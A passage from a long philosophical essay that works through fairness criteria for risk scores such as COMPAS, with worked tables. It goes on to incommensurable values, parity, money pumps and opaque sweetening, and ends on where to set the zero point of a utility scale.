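2. If PPV is the predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
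3. The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend.

The N cancels, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a score has the same predictive value and the same miss rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for the groups must differ, unless it produces no false positives. Suppose that each group has 1,000 members and that, in both groups, 70% of the people the score flags go on to reoffend and the score flags 70% of reoffenders.

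| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Right flags | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| Predictive value | 350/500 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

An innocent member of group 1 is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group 2, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. A court could equalise the false positive rates at 30% by flagging another 180 innocent people in group 2, but only 37% of the flags in that group would be correct. Or it could equalise them at 7.5% and keep the predictive value at 70%, but it would flag only 17.5% of the reoffenders in group 1, compared with 70% in group 2.

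By the formula, the difference in base rates explains only part of the gap in Broward County, where the false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Base rates account for a factor of 1.6. The score's higher detection rate for black reoffenders accounts for another factor of 1.4, and its slightly higher predictive value for black defendants offsets part of this. If the score had detected the same 52% of reoffenders in both groups, with the predictive values unchanged, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 33% instead of 45%. Achieving this might have required a different cutoff for each race, which many people would also call unfair.

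Chouldechova also calculated how the gap in false positive rates affects punishment under a simple policy with one penalty for low scores and a harsher one for high scores. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty differs between the two groups by that gap multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a high score added a year in jail, then based on the Broward figures, black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who did not.

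Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities rather than flags. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for reoffenders: their average score is the same in both groups.
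- Balance for everyone else: their average score is also the same in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The two imaginary groups show why. Calibrated scores must add up to the number of reoffenders in each group. Let y be the average score of reoffenders in both groups, and x the average score of everyone else in both groups. Group 1 then requires 500y + 500x = 500, so x = 1 − y. Group 2 requires 200y + 800x = 200, so x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0.

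Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. Their result also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer. A county that dropped COMPAS and went back to human predictions would therefore still face the conflict, but it would no longer have the figures needed to detect it.

### People, coins and rooms

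The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that most of the conditions in these theorems were never requirements of fairness, though many people took the theorems to mean that every realistic prediction is unfair to somebody. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) recasts the problem as predicting whose coin will land heads. Each person randomly receives a biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a second random draw sends each person to room A or room B.

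The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score. It predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. It ignores the room, which has no influence on the coin. No other method can be expected to do as well. Hedden calls this predictor perfectly fair, and nobody in either room seems to have grounds for complaint.

Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes for simplicity that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest. Ten of the 20 people in each room then get heads, so the base rates are equal. The predictor violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden lists from the fairness literature.

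| Criterion: the rooms should have equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores for people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average scores for people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rates | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rates | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive values for "heads" | 75% | 60% |
| Predictive values for "tails" | 87.5% | 60% |
| Ratios of false positive rate to miss rate | 3 | 1 |
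| Overall error rates | 20% | 40% |
| Shares of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Ratios of predicted heads to actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Only calibration within groups is satisfied, because three-quarters of the coins labelled 0.75 land heads in both rooms. The rooms differ on every other criterion because the coins in room B have probabilities closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. The predictor therefore makes more mistakes in room B, even though it treats everyone the same way.

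The example counts against both sides in the COMPAS dispute. In it, the error rates that ProPublica cited are unequal, and so are the predictive values that Northpointe relied on. Hedden grants that violating such a criterion may be evidence that something is wrong with a predictor, such as a hidden use of race, but denies that it is unfair in itself. He also says that calibration is probably not enough for fairness. If a calibrated score has bad effects on a disadvantaged group, the fault may lie in society or in what officials do with the score. He compares this with a rush-hour driving charge, which costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes.

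### What the coins leave out

Hedden admits that the rooms are not much like races, because the rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how anyone's coin lands. He replies that this doesn't matter, because a single fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require that criterion.

That objection holds if the criterion was meant to cover all groups. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, limit the question to "socially salient" groups such as sexes, ethnic groups and religions, and exclude groups without social meaning, such as people with an even house number. The people in room A seem to be like those with even house numbers, so the rooms cannot refute a criterion that applies only to socially salient groups.

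But the defender still has to explain why social meaning would make unequal error rates unfair. Suppose a government starts to persecute everyone in room B after they have their coins. The rooms now have social meaning, yet predicting a coin toss from the label is as fair as before. Whether the prediction is fair is much less clear if the persecution decided who got which coin. Hedden's lottery rules that out, but the Broward County questionnaire covers jobs, housing and arrests, all of which past discrimination can affect.

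Hedden does consider a version with an unfair background. He imagines assigning real people to the two rooms at random, each with a calibrated prediction of whether they will reoffend. The criteria can still fail, even though nobody has suffered because of their room. This counts against the idea that the example depends on coins. But the random assignment again removes the link between group and injustice that worried critics of COMPAS.

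The coin example also assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. COMPAS has to learn from arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. Suppose that 400 people commit another crime in each of two groups of 1,000, but that police arrest 90% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 36% and 24%. Calibration was the only test that survived the coin example, but a score that is perfectly calibrated to arrests will still rate the more heavily policed group as riskier on average, although both groups behaved the same.

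*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) makes a different objection. An experimenter can find a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't release a defendant a thousand times and count the crimes, so it has to use data about other people. The paper compares two car insurers, one that bases a customer's premium on that customer's own driving and one that bases it on the records of drivers of the same age and sex. The second insurer's customer seems to have a complaint, because other people's accidents raise the premium. Viganò and colleagues argue that predicting from other people's behaviour needs a justification, and that equal error rates might be part of it. Hedden's example would then not apply to COMPAS, because the coin predictor never needed that justification.

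This distinction marks a real difference, but it does not show, and is not meant to show, that any particular criterion is necessary. Its proponents also accept that using data about others is often justified, for example when a doctor is choosing a treatment. Some philosophers doubt the distinction. Frederick Schauer argued that even judging someone on their own record relies on generalisations about how people with such records behave.

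One of Hedden's variations shows how a change of vocabulary can affect moral judgement. Suppose that the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all those in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and all those in room B have a 0.3 chance. A calibrated predictor must now take the room into account. Hedden says that if forced to choose between calibration and ignoring group membership, he would be inclined to keep calibration. That seems harmless with coins, but when the predictions are about defendants and the groups are races, it means giving a defendant a higher risk score for being black. Someone who accepted the rule for coins might have good reason to reconsider, as the insurance executives in Tetlock's experiment did when they learned who lived in the high-risk neighbourhoods.

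### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

People usually defend calibration by saying it makes a score "mean the same thing" for every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration can't do this, because everyone belongs to many groups. A score may be calibrated for black and white defendants but not for young black women or for men with jobs. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because for any other, one could define a group containing exactly the people it gets wrong.

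In one of Hu's examples, an insurer gives a risk score of 1/10 to three kinds of driver.

| Driver with a score of 1/10 | Share who have an accident |
|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 2.5% |
| Young, bad credit | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 3.75% |

The two kinds of young driver are equally common, so 3.75% of young drivers with this score have an accident, the same as for old drivers. The score overstates risk equally for young and old drivers. But among drivers with bad credit, the young are riskier than the old. So whether the same score means the same thing for a young and an old driver with bad credit depends on which group the insurer compares them with. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

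This issue doesn't arise for Hedden's coins, because the label gives each coin's own chance of heads and nothing else about its owner matters. Hu thinks invented cases often mislead in this way. They describe people by one or two features and make some facts vivid while leaving out others. Hu's example is a table by the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which an insurer judges all drivers by their credit, although credit is related to accidents only among older drivers. Readers may accept this because the table gives no other information. They might be less forgiving of a real insurer that had plenty of data about young drivers and used none of it.

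Hu also uses invented cases and doesn't want philosophers to give them up, which seems the right attitude to Hedden's example. The example is a good argument against the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it gives little reason to trust a particular calibrated score. Even calibration may not be a general requirement for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that when people hire staff without algorithms, we do not usually think a lack of calibration makes the process unfairly biased.

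### Are formal definitions neutral?

Some critics think the trouble starts before anyone chooses between criteria. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues warn computer scientists about several "traps", ways an abstract model can leave out what makes a system fair or unfair. One is to study the algorithm without the people and institutions around it. A risk score might have equal error rates while judges follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others, and nobody would discover this by checking the score alone. Another is to assume that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness, which people also settle through argument and legal procedure.

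In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green argues that the impossibility theorems seem to block progress only because researchers limit themselves to a single decision. Under his alternative, substantive fairness, they would ask what social conditions made the groups differ and whether the decision has to do so much harm. For a score used before trial, reducing that harm could mean jailing fewer people. Green and Hu had already complained in 2018 that calling the conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

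The mathematics still applies under Green's proposal. If the imaginary court jails only one in ten of the people the score flags, chosen at random, the share of innocent people who are jailed falls from 30% to 3% in group 1 and from 7.5% to 0.75% in group 2. Innocent people in group 1 are still four times as likely to be jailed as those in group 2. But the number of innocent people in jail falls from 210 to 21, which most people would consider a bigger improvement than any rearrangement of the original errors. If a flag brought help with finding a job instead of jail, the higher false positive rate would benefit group 1. The rate is calculated the same way in each case, so it can't show on its own who has a grievance.

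Other researchers emphasise what explicit formulas reveal. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues argue that discrimination by people is hard to prove because they may hide their reasons or not know them. But whoever builds an algorithm has to choose an outcome to predict, inputs and training data, and an investigator can examine each choice and test what happens when the inputs change. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas and colleagues similarly argue that formalising a decision forces people to state what they want from it. They add that computing can also show when a technical fix is not enough.

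The COMPAS case shows both gains and losses. ProPublica could count the errors because Broward County had recorded a number for each defendant, whereas a judge's hunch leaves no such record. The theorems then showed that no redesign of the formula could satisfy everyone while the base rates differed. But the company that owns the formula keeps it secret, so outsiders could examine its results and not its workings. The benefits that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe depend on rules that require disclosure. The public numbers also drew much research towards error rates and predictive values, and there is no equivalent formula for whether a county should hold so many people before trial.

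*The Rube Goldberg Machine of Morality*, an essay on moral argument, takes the more radical view that "there is no neutral ground" in political debate, and that even calls to separate morality from politics can be political. This view is too strong when applied to the theorems, because a defender and a critic of COMPAS can both check Chouldechova's algebra and get the same answer. It is much more plausible when applied to the definitions, since calling one rate "the fairness measure" favours whoever does well on it. Chouldechova avoided this problem by describing fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

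In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. They disagree both with people who want to forget about criteria and build a just society and with people who want engineers to look only at a model's performance. The coin reader passes their test even if room B is disadvantaged, because nobody could predict its coins better. An insurer that ignored useful data about a disadvantaged group of drivers could fail it. The test uses statistics, but it also requires judgements about who is disadvantaged and how much loss is reasonable.

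### Newer criteria and the role of injustice

Researchers are still proving theorems about which criteria are compatible. Eva has proposed replacing calibration with base rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that this weaker condition also conflicts with equal error rates, except in trivial cases. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) considers another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's attractive properties and is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. The conflict therefore depends partly on how strict the conditions are, though researchers still have to show that a condition is worth satisfying.

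The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which covers work up to 2025, says the field has "a hole at its very center" because researchers often fail to say what they think fairness requires and so talk past each other. It also describes newer proposals that start with a moral idea and then look for a statistic. For example, Babic and Johnson King (2025) think fairness requires caring equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that someone does not care equally about them.

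In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) consider the history that the coin example leaves out. They ask whether a score's value as evidence depends on structural injustice, and propose a counterfactual test of whether the score would still be good evidence without that injustice. Suppose that an earlier arrest predicts another arrest mainly because police keep returning to the same streets. Without the unequal policing, the earlier arrest would be much weaker evidence. If it predicts another arrest because the person habitually steals cars, it would still be good evidence in a fairer city. Both scores could be equally well calibrated and have identical error rates in the actual city, so none of Hedden's eleven criteria would distinguish them.

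## Options that cannot be ranked

A risk score gives every defendant one number, so a court can rank any two of them. The completeness axiom of expected utility theory requires that any two options can be ranked, but many philosophers think some ordinary choices violate it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes its main example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In 1986 Raz described someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) quotes Ruth Chang's version, in which the improvement is an extra ten dollars in salary, too little to settle the choice for most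 people torn between law and music.

Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Let A be the legal career, B the musical career, and A+ the legal career with slightly better pay.

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. So A is neither better nor worse than B, and the two are not equally good.

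No single utility function fits these judgements. Giving A and B different numbers contradicts the first premise. If both get 50, A+ must get more than 50, perhaps 50.1, which ranks it above B and contradicts the third premise.

Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, defend the principle behind the second premise, that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. The other two premises are easier to dispute because they rest on how the careers seem. But similar cases are easy to find wherever a judgement has several dimensions. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, mention the question of whether deafness or muteness damages a person's health more, which matters to anyone who wants to score health conditions.

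Forcing someone to choose between two options does not necessarily show that they rank one above the other. *A short dialogue on comparability of values* mocks the idea that it does by imagining someone in a room with two buttons, one for "one mile is heavier than one hour" and one for the reverse. Pressing a button would not show that miles have weight. The question about careers makes more sense than that, but someone who has to answer it may still pick arbitrarily, and so may people who make forced choices to produce preference data for AI.

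Philosophers disagree about what to call such cases. Raz uses "incomparable" and "incommensurable" interchangeably. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, calls options incommensurable if no common unit measures them precisely, and incomparable only if they cannot be compared at all. Dorr and colleagues call options incomparable whenever neither is at least as good as the other, which is the sense that matters for the completeness axiom.

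### A range of weights instead of one

Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) because he found it hard to accept even as a standard for perfectly rational people. He proved that if preferences among lotteries satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a utility function that gives every lottery a higher expected utility than any worse one. Anyone who maximises that function will never choose a lottery when a better one is available. But the function also assigns expected utilities to lotteries that the person has not ranked, so a higher expected utility does not always mean a better lottery.

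Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004) by using a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If some functions give it a higher expected utility and others a lower one, the two lotteries cannot be ranked. They proved that any preferences satisfying transitivity, independence and a form of continuity can be represented this way.

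For example, suppose someone scores the two careers for pay and artistic satisfaction. Law gets 8 for pay and 3 for satisfaction, so A = (8, 3). Music gets B = (4, 6), and the slightly better-paid legal career gets A+ = (8.5, 3). The total score is w × pay + (1 − w) × satisfaction, where w is the weight on pay. The person cannot settle on one weight but thinks anything from 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable.

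| Weight on pay | A: law | A+: law, slightly better paid | B: music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.65 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

A+ scores higher than A at every weight. B scores higher than A at low weights and lower at high ones, so neither is at least as good as the other. The same is true of A+ and B. The pay rise lowers the weight at which law overtakes music from about 0.43 to 0.4, but both values are inside the range. The numbers therefore match Raz's pattern exactly.

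A single weight would hide this. With a weight of 0.5, law beats music by 5.5 to 5, but with 0.4, music beats law by 5.2 to 5. Either result seems to show which career is better, but it depends on the weight the analyst picked.

Some options can still be ranked despite the range of weights. If the pay score for law rose to 11, law would be better than music, because its total would be at least as high at every weight. If the score fell to 6, music would be better. Each total changes at a steady rate as the weight changes, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

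A range of weights would also have suited Denver, where the policymakers could not agree on weights. An analyst who considered every weight from a third to a half for stopping power would have reported that neither of the imaginary bullets P and Q was better overall and that the choice depended on the weights.

The ends of the range are arbitrary too (why 0.3 and not 0.29?), so the range replaces one doubtful number with two. But the mistakes are less serious. Making the range too wide can leave two options unranked when one is really better, but it can't rank the worse one higher, which a wrong single weight can do.

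### Five explanations of the gap

The formulas do not show why the weights differ. Raz thinks that in such cases there is no fact about whether one option is better or the two are equally good. Besides the small-improvement argument, he appeals to the way people value relationships. People offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month are usually indignant. He thinks that refusing to trade companionship for money is part of what it takes to have that kind of companionship. He does not say that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. If he is right, the anger Tetlock found when people put prices on sacred values can express an accurate view of those values.

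Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Raz's point also gives little support to the claim that the two careers are incomparable, because nobody thinks that comparing law with music disqualifies a person from either. That claim has to rest on the small-improvement argument.

Chang accepts that argument but thinks it shows something else. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that one small change in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable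 with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, there must be a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par".

This reasoning is open to doubt because it resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but removing enough grains one at a time does not. A principle that looks safe at every step may fail somewhere along the way. In the example with weights, lowering the pay score for law from 6.5 to 6 is a small change in one respect, but it takes the careers from unranked to ranked. Using the same numbers, Chang could describe this as a move from being on a par to being worse, and Raz could describe it as the end of incomparability.

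The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz gives parity a clearer meaning. On his account, two options are on a par if it is rational to prefer either one to the other. This explains why two sensible people can disagree about the careers without either making a mistake. But his method combines preferences, and the lack of them, with what reason requires or permits. This allows fifteen possible relations between options, so if he is right, four relations may not be enough.

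The philosopher John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness. He compares a fixed musical career with a series of legal careers, ordered from worst to best. The musical career is clearly better than the worst legal careers and clearly worse than the best, but for those in the middle, neither law nor music seems better. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that these middle legal careers are better than the musical one, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

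The 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the "collapsing principle" on which his argument depends: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose Raz were right that, in the middle of the zone, it is plainly false that either career is better. The zone would surely still have blurred edges. For a legal career within the blurred upper edge, it would be plainly false that the musical career is better, but neither true nor false that the legal career is better. By the principle, the legal career would then be better, which contradicts the assumption that the edge is blurred. This problem doesn't arise if the whole zone is vague, because then neither comparison is plainly false.

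Carlson (2004) calls the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, and Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample. A sculptor is halfway through soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, so it is neither true nor false that the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze, without the crown, is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it isn't false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier. The same reasoning implies that the statue is lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd.

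Vagueness may still be the right explanation, because everyone already accepts that ordinary words have borderline cases. Chang replies that people can settle whether a borderline man is bald by deciding how to use the word, but someone who decides to call law the better career still faces a real question about whether it is. The set of weights can also represent vagueness, if each weight is one acceptable way to make "better" precise. One career is at least as good as the other under every weight, so it would be true that one of them is at least as good, although nothing determines which.

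One career might also be better than the other, even though we don't know which. This explanation is the simplest, because it leaves the completeness axiom and the rest of utility theory intact. It also explains why we still don't know after a small improvement to one career, just as someone who can't tell which of two sealed boxes is heavier still can't tell after adding a gram to one.

But ignorance explains the choice itself less well. If that person wins a prize for picking the heavier box and thinks each is equally likely to be heavier, the extra gram is a reason to pick the box that got it. An extra ten dollars doesn't seem to settle the choice of career in the same way. A set of scales would also show which box is heavier, but Andersson and Herlitz point out that studying the options and asking experts doesn't seem to help with choices like the one between careers.

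Dorr and colleagues defend completeness by appealing to the logic of ordinary comparisons. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But if the papers could be incomparable, the first claim could be true and the second false. They find the same pattern with "healthier", "more beautiful" and even made-up adjectives, so they think it is part of how comparisons work.

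Their other main argument uses the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Suppose Raz is right about the two careers. Then any two legal careers that differ by ten dollars a year should both be incomparable with some musical career. We can therefore build a chain of alternating legal and musical careers, from a very good one to a bad one, in which each career is incomparable with the next. Somewhere in the chain, a good career must be next to one that isn't good. By the principle, the good one is better, so the two are comparable after all.

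In the example with weights, a defender of incomparability has to accept that one career can be good and another not good without the first being better. Suppose a career is good if it scores at least 4.6 at every reasonable weight. Music is then good, since it never scores below 4.8, and law is not, since it scores 4.5 when the weight is 0.3. Yet music isn't better than law, because law scores 6 and music 4.8 when the weight is 0.6. This sounds strange in English, but it is not a contradiction. It may be what happens when "good" sets a minimum standard and "better" compares everything. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that use the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't.

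Full comparability also has strange results. If the pay of a legal career rises ten dollars at a time, one of those rises must make law at least as good as music when it wasn't before. Dorr and colleagues say that this is no harder to believe than that one cent can turn a career that isn't good into a good one. They think that people who deny that either career is better mean only that neither is definitely better. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further controversial conclusions from comparability, and admit that opponents may treat them as reasons to reject it.

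An analyst can use a range of weights without settling this debate, because the vagueness view and Dorr and colleagues' view both leave people unable to say which weight is right. The analyst has a good reason to use a single number only if people don't know the right weight but can say how probable each candidate is. Someone who thinks every weight from 0.3 to 0.6 is equally likely to be right can use the average, 0.45, at which law scores higher, by 5.25 to 5.1. That treats doubt about values like doubt about facts. Some philosophers treat disagreement between moral theories the same way, although the theories may be incomparable.

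### What to choose when nothing is best

In textbook decision theory, people should choose an option that is at least as good as every other. Neither law nor music meets this standard, because neither is at least as good as the other. Sen proposed a weaker rule, under which people may choose any option that is not worse than any other available one. This rule permits both law and music. It also permits the better-paid version of law, but if that version is available, it rules out ordinary law.

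The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which allows an option only if it is best according to at least one of the relevant considerations. The two rules can disagree. Suppose the person could also become a lawyer for musicians, with scores of 6 for pay and 4.3 for artistic satisfaction. This career beats law when the weight is 0.3, by 4.81 to 4.5, and beats music when the weight is 0.6, by 5.32 to 4.8. It is not worse than either, so Sen's rule allows it. But at every weight, either law or music beats it, so Levi's rule excludes it if each weight counts as a consideration.

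Anyone who follows Levi's rule can point to a reasonable weighting that supports their choice. But the compromise is never more than 0.68 behind the best career, while law can be 0.9 behind and music 1.2. Someone who expects to keep changing their mind about the weights might sensibly choose the compromise.

Chang thinks Sen's rule makes choosing too easy. In her view, a justified choice needs some positive comparison between the options, so if they are incomparable, reason can't justify choosing either one. She regards parity as a positive comparison, which is one reason it matters to her whether the careers are on a par or incomparable. Raz replies that a person who has good reasons for each career is justified in choosing either.

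For one person choosing a career, the lack of a single answer may be welcome. Andersson and Herlitz suggest that it leaves room for people to decide who they want to be. That freedom is less useful to a city council, because its choices affect people who may have wanted a different weighting. Trying a range of weights can give the council a shortlist and show what people still disagree about, but it also needs a fair way to pick from the list, such as a vote.

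### Money pumps

The best-known argument that rational people must have complete preferences is that incomplete ones can lose them money, through what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose someone has the better-paid legal career, A+. Neither A+ nor music is better, so they may switch to music. Later they may also switch from music to the ordinary legal career, A. They are then back in law with lower pay, although every step was permissible. If someone offers to restore the old salary for a small fee, they have reason to accept, and the switching can start again.

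The argument is weaker here than against cyclic preferences. In the council's cycle over three bullets, a majority prefers each new bullet to the last and would pay for every swap. The person with incomplete preferences has no reason to make the first two switches and could decline them. Still, Sen's rule allows a series of choices that is certain to leave someone worse off, and a critic can say that a theory of rational choice should forbid such a series.

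Nien-hê Hsieh, a philosopher who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that someone who keeps switching between law and music will not succeed at either, and that the reasons for taking up a career are also reasons to stay in it. This reply works for careers and perhaps for marriages, but not for goods that remain equally useful however often they are swapped.

Broome's reply is more general. Someone who chooses music over the better-paid legal career has also chosen it over any worse legal career. They can change their mind later, but then they have to disown the earlier choice. On this view, they can end up worse off than necessary without being irrational, as long as they don't stand by both decisions at once.

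Chang thinks people can create reasons by committing themselves. When the options are on a par, the facts do not favour either, but someone who commits to music gains a new reason to stick with it. Anders Herlitz objects that theories like this, which add a second step when the first leaves a choice open, break a plausible rule of consistency. Under this rule, an option that is acceptable on a long menu must stay acceptable when the menu gets shorter. Such theories can also lead back to money pumps, although Herlitz thinks further conditions on the second step might prevent this.

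A simple policy of never accepting an option worse than one you have already given up also stops the pump. The person who left A+ for music would then refuse A. But the right choice now depends on the past. Two clarinettists with the same values and the same offer of a job in law would have to answer differently if only one of them had once turned down a better-paid version of it. This drawback seems minor, since people often take account of what they gave up to get where they are.

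### A coin toss with a bonus

In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare described a harder puzzle, often called opaque sweetening. It involves only one choice, so no policy about past choices can help. Let B+ be a slightly more satisfying musical career, with scores of (4, 6.5). Someone must choose between two gambles on a fair coin without seeing how it lands.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | A+: law, slightly improved | B+: music, slightly improved |
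| Gamble Y | B: music | A: law |

Gambles X and Y each give an even chance of law or music, but X adds a small bonus either way, so X seems obviously better. Yet if the coin lands heads, X gives law plus the bonus and Y gives music, and if it lands tails, X gives music plus the bonus and Y gives law. In both cases, neither result is better than the other. The person therefore knows in advance that they will have no reason to be glad they chose X, however the coin lands.

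Hare argues that the person should "take the sugar" and choose X. X also has the higher expected utility under every utility function in the set. When the weight is 0.3, X has an expected utility of 5.2 and Y has 4.95, and when it is 0.6, X has 5.65 and Y has 5.4. The gap is 0.25 at every weight because the differences between law and music cancel out, leaving only the bonus.

Other philosophers disagree, and the encyclopedia entry reports little consensus. Their case is strongest if reasons for choosing a gamble must come from reasons for preferring its results. They ask where X's advantage could come from if its result is not better when the coin lands heads and not better when it lands tails. This question never arises with complete preferences, because a gamble with a higher expected utility must then give a better result in at least one case.

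The calculation in favour of X also assumes that the weight on pay is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the weight is instead 0.3 for heads and 0.6 for tails, Y has an expected utility of 5.7 and X has 4.83. If the range of weights represents a single standard that is vague or unknown, it makes no sense for that standard to change with the coin, and X is clearly better. If there is no standard, as Raz thinks, it is less clear why the weight has to be the same in both cases.

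## Where zero lies on a scale of value

Expected utility theory compares lotteries using only the differences between utilities, so people are free to choose which outcome scores zero. Yet people care a great deal about zero, because it separates good from bad and gains from losses. In *Choosing the Zero Point* (2020), the pseudonymous writer orthonormal suggests choosing a different zero as a remedy for despair.

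The essay imagines Ursula, who has a utility function U over possible worlds, and Vader, whose utility function V always equals U + 1, so the two make the same choices. But most people treat their everyday world as roughly zero, and learning of terrible suffering nearby, such as that of farm animals, seems to put the world far below zero. Some deny the suffering, some feel too guilty to rest, and some despair because they could never get the world back to where they thought it was.

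The essay proposes setting zero at the world as it now appears. The suffering is as bad as before and relieving it does as much good, but relief now counts as a gain instead of a smaller debt. The idea came from an essay by Rob Bensinger, who recommended presenting animal welfare as an unusual opportunity to do good rather than as a minimum standard of decency. Bensinger's essay persuaded orthonormal to eat much less meat, though other essays had made the same arguments. This is one person's experience, and the essays may have differed in other ways.

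The remedy needed a correction, because a world that keeps getting worse soon falls below any zero fixed today. The revised zero is how the world would go if a random member of a person's reference class, such as people with the same job, took that person's place. The scale then measures the person's contribution, not the state of the world. A commenter pointed out that this also gives people a reason to think badly of their peers, since anyone looks better next to a worse group.

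### Aiming for good enough

Ursula and Vader agree because both always choose the best option. The commenter also objected that many people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a donor chooses the smallest charitable gift with a utility of at least zero.

| Gift | Original utility | Utility after adding 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | −2 |
| 5% of income | −6 | 2 |
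| 20% of income | 1 | 9 |

This person gives 20% on the original scale and 5% after the reset, while someone who wanted the highest utility would give 20% on either scale. The satisficer could keep giving 20% by raising the standard from 0 to 8 along with the numbers, but then 5% would feel as inadequate as it did before. Leaving the standard at 0 relieves that feeling and also reduces the gift.

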